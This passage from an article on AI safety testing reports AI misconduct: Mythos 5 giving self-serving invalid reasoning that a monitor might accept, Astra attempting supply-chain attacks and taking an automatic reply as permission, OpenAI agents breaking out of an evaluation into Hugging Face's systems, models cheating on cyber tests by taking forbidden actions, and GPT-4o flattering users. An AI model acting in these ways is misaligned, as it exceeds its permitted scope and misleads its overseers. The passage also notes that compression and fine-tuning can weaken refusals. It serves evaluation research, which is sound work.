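The same behaviour could make monitoring less effective. When the researchers asked whether the project's maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave many bad arguments, and every one the researchers counted as clearly invalid favoured the answer that would let it continue. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers also use such files. A monitor that reads such reasoning may accept it. Anthropic reviewed a similar incident of its own and concluded that its monitor probably wouldn't have flagged it.

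Tests of long tasks can also exaggerate how often misconduct happens. AISI designed its scenarios to tempt the models, and most began after many failed attempts. In the ten scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most often, it completed the attack in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added one sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. The true rate with that sentence is plausibly between about 3% and 19%, which is still clearly much lower than before. A business that gives its agents precise instructions may therefore see far less of this behaviour.

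Supervision also affects how a system behaves. In those ten scenarios, Astra asked permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as permission. A human supervisor could have refused, but a company that leaves agents running overnight might send them a similar automatic reply.

OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI ran Astra and Sol on 54,218 simulated tasks based on its employees' coding work. Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post from the software security company Socket. Both results could be right, since Astra may behave better than Sol in everyday programming but worse when it gets stuck on a hacking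 challenge. OpenAI's result is probably more relevant to choosing a coding assistant, and AISI's to deciding whether to leave an agent alone with a difficult security task.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI says the incident exposed vulnerabilities in how it ran training and evaluations. It has since tightened its controls and now requires models to pass alignment tests before employees can use them widely. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures doesn't show that a model is reliable in every setting.

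Days before its own incident came to light, AISI reported that every model it tested had tried to cheat on some of its cybersecurity evaluations by taking forbidden or out-of-scope actions. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives a rate of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI has since built its supply-chain test from known incidents, which is a good way to catch the same failures again, but it admits that the problem of detecting failures no earlier model has shown is still unsolved.

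### Updates and altered copies

A test result can also become outdated when the developer updates the model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month and could not have been withdrawn in the same way. Tests of the old GPT-4o understated the risk of the new one, but an update can also fix a weakness, and then the old result overstates the risk.

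Even a change meant only to save memory alters the weights. To compress a model, engineers often round each weight $w$ to the nearest multiple of some step size $s$:

$$\hat w=s\cdot\operatorname{round}(w/s).$$

Compressing a model rounds its weights. With a step of 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. Storing each weight in four bits allows only 16 possible values within a group of weights that share a step size. The compressed model usually behaves much like the original, but its refusals may not be exactly as strong. Since many people run compressed copies at home, testers should include at least one popular compressed version in their tests.

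The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI tries to keep results current by listing changes that should trigger a new test. Tse and colleagues name five:

- the training data;
- the methods used after pre-training, such as safety training;
- the model's architecture;
- its ability to use tools or act as an agent;
- the way the developer releases it.

Developers should retest whatever a change affects rather than repeat the whole suite every time. If a developer connects a chatbot to a web browser, for instance, it should test what the model does with the browser. If it publishes the weights of a model that it had previously only hosted, the tests need to cover fine-tuning by strangers.

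The list is sensible, but it omits compression, a new system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model), changes to the filters around the model, and newly discovered attacks. A change also has to be "material", which leaves the developer a lot of discretion.

The triggers also don't help much once other people change an open-weight model, since the original developer may never hear about it. People have deliberately removed refusals from thousands of copies, and fine-tuning for harmless purposes can accidentally weaken them in others. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to consider a range of possible descendants before release, not just the model they are about to publish.

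An average over those descendants would be misleading. Suppose a model has 1,000 altered copies, of which 990 refuse nearly every harmful request and ten refuse none. On average, the copies look very safe, but a person who wants harmful help will look for one of the ten. Most users won't do this, so the average might be a reasonable guide to what they experience.

A model's test results may not apply to fine-tuned copies of it. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but that fine-tuning might undo its effect. A certificate based on the released model could therefore be accurate but of little use to a buyer assessing a fine-tuned copy.

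A developer's fixes don't automatically reach copies of an open model that others have fine-tuned. A hospital that fine-tunes such a model on its own records should test its copy before staff use it, and again after each later round of training, because nobody else is likely to.
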